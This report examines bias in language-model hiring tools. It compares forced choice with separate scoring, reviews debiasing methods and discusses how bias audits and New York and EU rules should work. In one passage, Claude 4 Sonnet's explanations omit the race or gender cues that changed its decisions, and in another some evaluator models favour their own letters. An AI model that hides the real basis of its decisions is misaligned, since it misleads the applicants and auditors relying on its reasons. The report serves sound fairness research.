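| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
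| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues describe these as reductions of 17% to 63%, although the drop from 79% to 23% is a reduction of 71%.

The vote looks like the better remedy, but much of its effect could come from added randomness. If the two small models voted at random, they would agree half the time and decide the result, favouring each side equally often. Otherwise the large model would decide. That alone would halve the bias. It would also make the system worse at picking the better CV, so an employer would need to check accuracy before using this method. The researchers didn't test either remedy on shortlists or individual scores.

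### Scoring cover letters one at a time

A preference for certain AI writers can appear without any direct comparison. In an experiment by Pagan and colleagues, 11 models each wrote a cover letter for each of the same 500 applications, 50 for each of ten jobs. All letters had the same gender-neutral signature. Nine of the models then scored the applications individually from 1 to 10, four times each. The table shows how far applications with letters by three of the writers scored above or below the average for the same candidate.

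| Writer | Letter alone | Letter with CV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Pagan and colleagues describe a consistent hierarchy of writers, but only the bottom of it stayed the same when the CV was included. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, two models small enough for an applicant to run on a laptop, came last with or without the CV, while the order of the others changed considerably. The average correlation between two evaluators' rankings of the writers also fell from 0.63 to 0.27 when the CV was included.

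Some evaluators gave higher scores to letters they had written themselves. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. But all the evaluators together gave DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters an extra 0.10 points, so only about half of the 0.22 looks like self-preference.

The researchers then used only the scores to calculate which letter would win if two writers had written for the same candidate. Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters would have won 56% of these contests on average, and Llama 3.1 8B's would have won 36%.

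The effect was smaller when the candidates differed. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the letters for the 25 stronger candidates for each job, and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote them for the 25 weaker ones. The difference in writers pushed an average of 1.8 stronger candidates out of the top 25, while ordinary variation in the scores already pushed out about two.

A preference for a name fits the definition of preferential treatment better than these preferences do. Evaluators gave the most credit to letters whose content was close to the job advertisement, and a human recruiter might reasonably do the same. Measurable features of the writing explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. An applicant with a weaker writing tool is still at a disadvantage, but partly because of the letter's content.

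Comparing these scores with the choices in Xu and colleagues' experiment wouldn't show whether choosing amplifies the preference. Their experiment used older models and mainly compared AI summaries with human ones, while these scores are only for AI letters. A direct test would show the same evaluators pairs of these cover letters and require them to choose one. The resulting win rates could then be compared with those already predicted from the scores, such as 56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

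## Which changes to the prompt raise or lower the preference?

Hiding names and gender is the most reliable way to weaken a model's preference, although other details in a CV can still reveal the candidate's group. Telling the model to ignore these cues often fails. Allowing ties and drawing lots between near-equal candidates limits the effect of a slight preference, but also lets some weaker candidates win.

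Each change affects a different part of the decision. Researchers have tested most of these changes on single candidates or pieces of text, so there is little direct evidence about forced choices between people.

| Change | What it acts on | Tested on choices between people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing someone for a benefit or a harm | How the model uses the cue | Yes |
| Hiding names and gender | The cue | Partly |
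| Telling the model to ignore the cue | The weight of the cue | Not for names |
| Editing the model's internal representations | The cue, inside the model | No |
| Analysing each candidate before comparing | The comparison | No |
| Allowing ties | The final pick | Yes |
| Drawing lots between tied candidates | The final pick | No |

### What the choice is for

For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a woman and a man in 24 situations. Being chosen benefited the person in 12 of them, such as promotions and mortgage applications, and harmed the person in the other 12, such as layoffs and evictions. The prompt included a document, a name and a line stating the gender for each person. Rozado presented every pair twice, swapping the names and genders the second time.

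| Decision | What the model saw | Women chosen | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Name and gender | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Favourable | Name only | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Unfavourable | Name and gender | 48.7% | 51.3% |

A single fixed preference can't easily explain these results. If a woman's name raised the models' opinion of a candidate by a fixed amount, they should have picked the man for about 56% of the layoffs and evictions. If they just tended to name the woman, they should have picked her about 56% of the time in both kinds of decision.

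A mixture of the two could produce these averages. A bias in women's favour worth 3.85 percentage points and a tendency to name women in either kind of decision worth 2.55 would add up to 6.4 points in favourable decisions and nearly cancel out in unfavourable ones. Alternatively, the unfavourable cases may have been less close, so that the documents left less room for any bias. The candidate listed first won 57.2% of favourable decisions, and this advantage also shrank or disappeared in unfavourable ones, which fits this explanation.

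The preference also varied among decisions of the same kind. It wasn't significant in the two medical situations, where the models allocated an organ or decided whom to treat first. Among the unfavourable decisions, the gap was significant only when the models assigned blame for a couple's conflict, and they more often blamed the man.

In favourable decisions, the models chose white candidates slightly less often, but the effect was very small (Cramér's V of 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1). It disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity. Unfavourable decisions showed no significant differences by ethnicity. So a model that favours women doesn't necessarily favour ethnic minorities to a similar degree.

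The favourable and unfavourable situations used different documents, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the question. A better test would show the model the same two CVs twice, asking once whom to hire and once whom to reject.

### Hiding the cue

Removing the gender line reduced women's lead in favourable decisions from 12.8 to 8.2 percentage points. The names still signalled gender, so the obvious next step is to remove them too.

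*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study, used software to replace each name with a placeholder. Women's advantage in individual scores fell from 0.139 points to almost zero. This was bound to happen because the women's and men's prompts were identical without the names. Any remaining difference was noise. Even at a temperature of zero, the two identical prompts received different scores 17% of the time.

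The study provides better evidence on whether hiding names is practical. The software found every name, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. An employer would need to check for refusals before relying on this method. A plain label such as "Candidate 17" might cause fewer refusals, but labels can introduce their own bias, as "Candidate A" did.

Anonymous CVs can still contain clues to a candidate's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a university's alumni network. The universities were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. When the prompt also described the employer, the models favoured candidates linked to the Black institutions. A university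 can also signal prestige or region, so the line doesn't signal race alone. Languages and hobbies had a similar effect in the Singapore CVs that Tan and colleagues tested.

These leftover clues matter most in a forced choice between matched candidates. If the hospital hides Emily's and James's names, the model still has to choose a candidate, and the order of the CVs or a hobby may decide which. Removing every clue would also remove some relevant information, such as where a candidate studied.

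### Telling the model to ignore the cue

In the Japanese study, the prompt with an anti-bias instruction kept the candidate's name but told the model to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average advantage fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.07 points, so more than half of the gap remained with this wording.

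Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. Each model read one CV and decided whether to interview the candidate. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no racial bias when given these instructions. The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page.

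When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps remained after the researchers deleted phrases from Meta's page that might have encouraged them, such as its mention of people from all backgrounds.

Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Some of that could be because a stricter standard changes how many CVs fall close to the cut-off. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of its written explanations mentioned either.

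The main results average over the four instructions, so they show that bias can persist despite an instruction, but not how large it would have been without one.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They added a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion to some prompts and asked for reasons in others. Neither change consistently reduced gender bias, although asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

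The study's measure of bias could miss a real improvement. It is one minus the p-value of a test for a difference between genders, so it reflects how certain a difference is rather than how large it is. With thousands of answers per test, the gap could halve and the p-value could still be close to zero.

None of these three studies used forced choice, and there appears to be no published test of an instruction to ignore names in a forced choice between matched candidates. The closest evidence comes from the instruction that partly reduced models' preference for CV summaries they had written themselves.

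Results in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* suggest that instructions would work differently when a model can't declare a tie. In its tests, models compared written answers, some of which had irrelevant source labels or citations. In one set of near-equal pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer 50.5% of the time when that answer had citations. Instructions to ignore citations reduced this to zero, but only by leading the model to declare ties.

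The same instructions led models to overlook real differences between answers. In another set of pairs, one answer in each pair had a gap in its reasoning, and two human annotators agreed on which was better in 91 of 100 pairs. Under an instruction to focus on correctness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie in the rest. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer 2% of the time. In a forced choice, a model can't declare a tie, so it would have to choose on some other basis, and the cue it was told to ignore might still determine its choice.

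### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

An employer that runs an open model can change the model itself. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that varies with race or gender and set it to a neutral value:

1. They ran the model on prompts about people from two groups, such as women and men, and averaged the activations for each.
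2. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction, u, that represents gender in that layer.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model read a new CV, they moved every activation, v, to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along u, which has length one. If women's average position is 3 and men's is 1, the midpoint is 2. CVs at 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2. The rest of each activation stays the same.

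This reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the CVs that revealed race through a university, even though the researchers had found the directions with a different set of prompts. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with a related method. Averaging the representation of race across applicants reduced bias in university admissions decisions by 37% to 57% in Gemma and 32% in Llama. The method carried over to hiring, but it could fail when the researchers reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race.

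Karvonen and Marks tested their edit to the model's activations on single yes-or-no decisions. In principle it should also work when two CVs share a prompt, because it would move both to the same midpoint, but this hasn't been tested. Employers who use a commercial model through its API can't make the edit because they can't change its activations.

*Acmite* (2026), which presents another method for reducing gender bias in models, includes an example close to a forced choice. The prompt describes a woman and a man who have identical interview results and are competing for one vacancy, and the model continues the story. The original model added a final interview, in which the woman was exceptionally creative and won the job. The edited model also added a final round but didn't link its criteria to either gender. This is a single storytelling example, so it is weak evidence of how either model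 would choose between real CVs.

### Analysing each candidate before comparing them

PREPAIR, the method that Jeong and colleagues proposed for judging written answers, acts on the comparison. It takes three prompts:

1. The model analyses answer A without seeing answer B.
2. It analyses answer B without seeing answer A.
3. It chooses between the answers with the help of both analyses.

The table shows how often the models agreed with the human verdict on the misleading and ordinary pairs described earlier.

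| Judge | Misleading pairs, plain comparison | Misleading pairs, PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs, plain comparison | Ordinary pairs, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 53.6% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 70.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

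Jeong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 24.48% on the misleading pairs, or about 11 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the weaker models, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Another table in the paper gives Llama's score with plain comparison as 61.4%, which would make its gain much smaller. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 lost about three points.

Extra writing alone doesn't explain the gains. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given both answers in one prompt but analysed them one after the other, it got only 37.6% of the misleading pairs right. Having it analyse each answer without the other in the prompt raised accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points, which is further evidence of a comparison effect in that model. Removing the other answer made no difference for GPT-4o.

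PREPAIR adds one prompt per applicant, and the employer can reuse the resulting analysis in every comparison involving that applicant. A single pair takes three prompts instead of one. With 50 applicants, comparing every pair would take 1,275 prompts instead of 1,225, and a knockout tournament would take 99 instead of 49. The comparison prompts would also be longer.

PREPAIR hasn't been tested on job candidates, and it may help less there. If a woman's name gives a candidate the same advantage whether or not the model sees another candidate, analyzing the candidates separately won't remove it. The analyses of Emily and James would be about equally positive, and the final prompt would still force a choice between them.

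A stronger version would compare the analyses without the original documents. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested something similar on written answers. One prompt recorded each answer's content without the citations, and a second prompt compared the records. The models then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a real difference. This cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a direct comparison. The first step also recorded what each answer lacked, so much of the judging may have happened in that step.

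For CVs, the first prompt could ask the model to list each applicant's experience and skills without the name. Any preference that affected the list would carry over to the comparison, so the employer should hide the name before the model writes the list.

### Allowing ties and drawing lots

A tie option changes only the final pick. It works well if the model uses it for equal candidates and not for unequal ones. In the experiment by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declared a tie for 95% of pairs of equally qualified software engineers. If the employer settled those ties by drawing lots, women would win at most 52.5% of the choices, even if the model picked the woman in every other pair. For Gemma 3 12B, which declared a tie only 37% of the time, the maximum would be 81.5%.

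The rate of ties can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt by hand without changing its meaning, Gemma's rate rose from 37% to 89%. A version rephrased by a language model lowered Claude's rate from 95% to 72%.

The main drawback is that models sometimes declare a tie when one candidate is better. When two CVs differed by one relevant qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one about 90% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 47%. For the median of the nine models, 93% of errors were ties rather than choices of the weaker candidate. Drawing lots would select the better candidate in half of those ties on average. If each model's errors on these close pairs were divided between ties and choices of the weaker candidate in its usual proportion, the better candidate would win about 95% of the time with Claude and 72% with Llama.

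Castleman and colleagues suggest that ties are safer than arbitrary choices when the stakes are high, and that a person could review the ties. But people often follow stereotypes when they break ties, which is an argument for using a lottery instead.

Lotteries can also work with individual scores. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) describes a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates get places outright and a weighted draw among the next group fills the rest. An unweighted version for the hospital could work like this:

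1. It sets a margin in advance, say 0.3 points.
2. It has three interview places, and the six applicants score 9.1, 8.7, 8.3 (Emily), 8.2 (James), 8.1 and 7.4. The third-highest score, 8.3, is the cut-off.
3. The first two applicants are more than 0.3 points above the cut-off, so they get interviews.
4. Emily, James and the applicant with 8.1 are within 0.3 points of it. They enter a draw for the last place, and each has a one-in-three chance.
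5. The applicant with 7.4 is out.

Without the draw, Emily would get the last place, even if her 0.1-point lead over James came entirely from her name.

A wider margin removes more of the preference but lets the weaker candidate win more often. Suppose again that there are two candidates for one job, a woman's name adds 0.1 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two scores differ by no more than the margin, the employer tosses a coin.

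| Margin | Woman wins when merits are equal | Better candidate wins when merits differ by 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 points | 71.1% | 93.2% |
| 0.2 points | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| 0.3 points | 53.8% | 75.0% |

The last column averages over both ways of assigning the names. In this example, nearly eliminating the preference means the better candidate loses a quarter of the time. Averaging several scores for each candidate would reduce the noise, so the employer could use a narrower margin and get a better trade-off.

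Rounded scores are a poor basis for a lottery because they create too many ties. In an experiment by Landesberg, a model judge scored four answers to the same question, and at least two tied for the top score in 99% of cases. Direct comparison usually found the better of two tied answers, while a coin toss would find it only half the time. An employer could therefore have the model compare the tied candidates first, with names hidden and ties allowed, and draw lots only if it still can't separate them.

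A fixed margin also creates a new cut-off. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example with two awards and eight proposals. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the second award. If a fourth proposal gains one point and enters the draw, the chances of those two fall to 33%, although their scores haven't changed. The paper proposes instead that each candidate's chance rise steadily with their score, from zero for the weakest to certainty for the strongest. A small bonus for a name would still change a candidate's chance, but only slightly.

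No published experiment appears to have combined a language model's hiring decisions with a lottery. A test could use CVs with known differences in merit and measure both the gap between groups and how often the better candidate is chosen at each size of difference.

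## Which format should a bias audit use?

A bias audit should use the employer's own format, cut-off, tie rule and mix of applicants. A forced choice is a useful extra test because it can reveal a slight preference with relatively few prompts. But the percentage it produces is a poor guide to what happens when an employer scores applicants separately.

The law is little help in choosing a format. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, but its formula for scores doesn't use the employer's own cut-off. US agencies are withdrawing their guidance on selection disparities, and the EU's main duties for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027.

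### The case for forced choice

The main argument for forced choice is that it detects preferences that ratings miss. In Rozado's results, models chose women 56.9% of the time, and an auditor needs about 410 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. Detecting the gap in ratings (d = 0.09) with the same reliability takes about 970 CVs, each rated under two names, or 1,940 prompts.

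Forced choice needs fewer responses to reveal the preference, but Rozado's ratings also revealed it once there were enough of them. A forced choice can also hide a preference completely. When GPT-4o-mini compared two weak CVs, it chose the second every time, so women and men were chosen equally often.

Supporters can also argue that employers often have to choose between a few similar finalists. Castleman and colleagues expect small differences in qualifications to be common in competitive hiring, where a firm may screen hundreds of thousands of résumés for one posting. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how often real applicants are nearly equal. The final choice may also belong to a person who has interviewed the candidates and knows things that weren't in their CVs.

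Near-ties also matter when the model scores each applicant separately. In a large pool, some applicants will score just above the cut-off and others just below it, so a slight preference can decide who gets an interview.

### The case against it

The most common worry about forced choice is that it turns a trivial preference into a large percentage. That percentage can exaggerate the harm if the employer scores candidates separately. But if the employer has the model choose between candidates, the percentage describes the outcomes applicants face, however small the preference behind it.

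An auditor can measure how strongly the model prefers one candidate by giving the other an advantage. If the model prefers Emily, the auditor could add experience to James's CV until the model picks each of them half the time, averaged over both orders of the CVs. The preference is slight if James needs three extra months and serious if he needs three years.

Another objection is that matched pairs are rarer in real pools than in experiments. Suppose women win 56.9% of near-ties, only one decision in five is a near-tie, and sex has no effect on the rest. Women then win 51.4% of all decisions, and the impact ratio is 0.95, compared with 0.76 among near-ties alone. An auditor who reports only the near-ties would mislead readers about this employer.

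An audit should test unequally qualified pairs as well as equal ones, and weight the results by how often each size of difference occurs in the employer's applications. It should also include real CVs. When Castleman and colleagues replaced their synthetic résumés with anonymised ones from a Reddit forum, models picked the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average and wrongly declared a tie ten points more often.

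Finally, many systems score applicants separately, so a forced-choice audit may test a process that the employer never uses. Greenhouse's recruitment software, for example, can score applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications. But other systems have to put applicants in a definite order, and some recruiters reportedly use general-purpose chatbots without their employer's approval. A recruiter who pastes in two CVs and asks which is better is using pairwise comparison, even if the company's official software scores applicants separately.

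### Passing on average, failing on the shortlist

Even an audit in the right format can miss a disparity if it stops at the scores. Suppose the hospital's tool scores each CV from 0 to 100, and 2,000 equally qualified women and 2,000 equally qualified men apply. Men's scores average 70 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A woman's name pulls the score a tenth of the way towards 70:

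score under a woman's name = 70 + 0.9 × (score under a man's name − 70)

A CV that scores 90 under James's name therefore scores 88 under Emily's, while one that scores 50 under his name scores 52 under hers. The gains and losses cancel out, so women also average 70. Cohen's d is zero, and an audit that compares average scores detects no bias.

The hospital interviews everyone who scores at least 85. A woman whose CV would have scored 86 under a man's name gets 84.4 and is not interviewed. The table shows the result at this cut-off and three others.

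| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 80 | 15.9% | 13.3% | 0.84 |
| 85 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| 90 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.58 |

The shortlist has about 134 men and 96 women, and it fails the four-fifths test.

Forced choice might not catch this either. If the model always picked the higher score, it would choose the man in every matched pair of above-average CVs and the woman in every pair of below-average ones. Across the whole pool, it would choose men and women equally often. The auditor would find the problem only by separating the strong pairs from the weak ones, or by applying the hospital's cut-off.

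A bias audit should reproduce the employer's whole process from prompt to decision, using the same prompt, model, settings, rounding, tie rule and cut-off, and a similar pool of applicants. If the employer scores each CV only once, an audit that averages five scores per CV would make the shortlist look more stable than it is.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, the clearest example of a legal audit requirement, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers tools used for screening as well as for final decisions, but only if the output carries enough weight, for example by counting more than any other criterion.

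The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives two formulas for the impact ratio:

- If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group.
- If the tool scores candidates, the auditor does the same with the scoring rates described earlier, which count everyone above the sample's median.

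Auditors must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules don't require ratios for age or disability. They cover rankings but have no separate formula for a tool that only ranks.

The two formulas can give different results for the same model. If the hospital's software applies the cut-off of 85 itself, it selects candidates, and the auditor reports 0.72. If the software only prints scores and a recruiter applies the cut-off, the required calculation uses the median, and the auditor reports 1.00. The same people get interviews in both cases. The rules set only minimum requirements, so an auditor could report both figures.

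One person's score can also change a small group's ratio substantially. The city's example of a scoring audit covers 168 people, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, which ties them for the highest scoring rate and gives them a ratio of 1.00. If only two had scored above it, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up about 2.4%.

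The law also limits the use of name swaps. Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning results from the tool's actual use. They may use test data, such as name swaps, only when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. Historical data show how large the disparity is among real applicants, but a name swap better isolates the effect of a name. An employer that wants to know both needs both tests, although the law doesn't require both.

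Where New York City allows test data, it requires only an explanation of their source, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An auditor could therefore get very different ratios from the same tool, depending on whether the CVs used were closely matched or very different.

The law has no pass mark, and an employer doesn't have to stop using a tool because of a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

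### Four million applications, job by job

An audit can also hide a disparity by combining different jobs. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online assessment games run by one vendor, pymetrics. Its algorithms scored how they played, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations.

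The study didn't involve language models, reading CVs or choosing between candidates, so it can't show which format is fairer. But what it shows about combining results applies to any format.

Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths. The researchers then looked at each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant, using this test:

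z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is their combined rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. The hospital's shortlist meets both conditions, with a z of about 2.6. With half as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 1.8, and the shortlist would no longer count as showing adverse impact.

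| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The percentages of positions account for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. Comparing each group with whichever group did best could still inflate the results a little. But the same method found adverse impact against white applicants in only 0.5% of positions, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

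Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In a version with invented numbers, the tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two types of job, both groups have an overall rate of 50%. The combined ratio is 1.00, but the ratio within each type of job is 0.67.

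The study shows disparities in outcomes, which aren't necessarily preferential treatment. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and didn't know how employers used the recommendations. About 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race. The researchers think this led them to undercount adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions with too little data.

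They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. New York's rules don't require this. A vendor can combine data from several employers, and according to the city's guide, those employers may have used the tool for different types of jobs.

Many positions attract too few applicants for separate audits to produce a reliable ratio. A name swap can help, since the auditor can run as many tests as needed with a single position's job description.

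### Federal and European rules

The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would finish rescinding part of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Its technical guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI hiring tools is no longer on its website, according to the National Law Review.

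Title VII still prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group. These prohibitions could also change, since Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that the Supreme Court will hear a disparate-impact case that may affect employment law.

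According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the opinion would require people who bring disparate-impact claims to show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes. They would also have to identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces less inequality.

On that view, an impact ratio alone would be weak evidence, and experiments would matter more. Swapping the name on a CV can show whether the name changed the outcome. Running both formats on the same candidates, some clearly better than others, can show whether one format reduces the disparity without selecting worse candidates. A tool that gives the same CV a lower score under a woman's name might also be challenged as disparate treatment, although such a claim normally requires proof of intent.

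The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which covers both scoring and forced choice. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and moved the date for hiring systems to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

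The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or a prompt format, so auditors will still have to choose and justify their own measures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This could make it easier to compare outcomes for real applicants. A name swap can avoid the need for such data because the auditor assigns the names.

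### What an audit report should state

A reader can't interpret an impact ratio without knowing how the auditor produced it. The table lists what a report should include, with entries from an imaginary audit of the hospital's tool.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | One CV per prompt, scored from 0 to 100, with the exact prompt, model version and settings attached |
| Tie option | Equal scores allowed, and everyone on the cut-off gets an interview |
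| Order balancing | Not needed for the scores; an extra forced-choice test showed every pair in both orders |
| Candidate similarity | 4,000 CVs from the hospital's usual range of applicants, plus 400 matched pairs grouped by quality |
| Number of reruns | One score per CV, as in normal use, then four reruns to see how much the shortlist changed |
| Cut-off | 85, which 5.8% of applicants reached |
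| Result in scores | Women and men both averaged 70, but women's scores had a smaller spread (9 against 10) |
| Result in selections | 4.8% of women and 6.7% of men passed, an impact ratio of 0.72 |

The report should give both results for each position, with the number of applicants in each group and a margin of error. If a vendor commissions the audit for many customers, the auditor may not know which cut-off each one will use, so the report can give the impact ratio at several cut-offs. Each employer can then use the result for the cut-off closest to its own.
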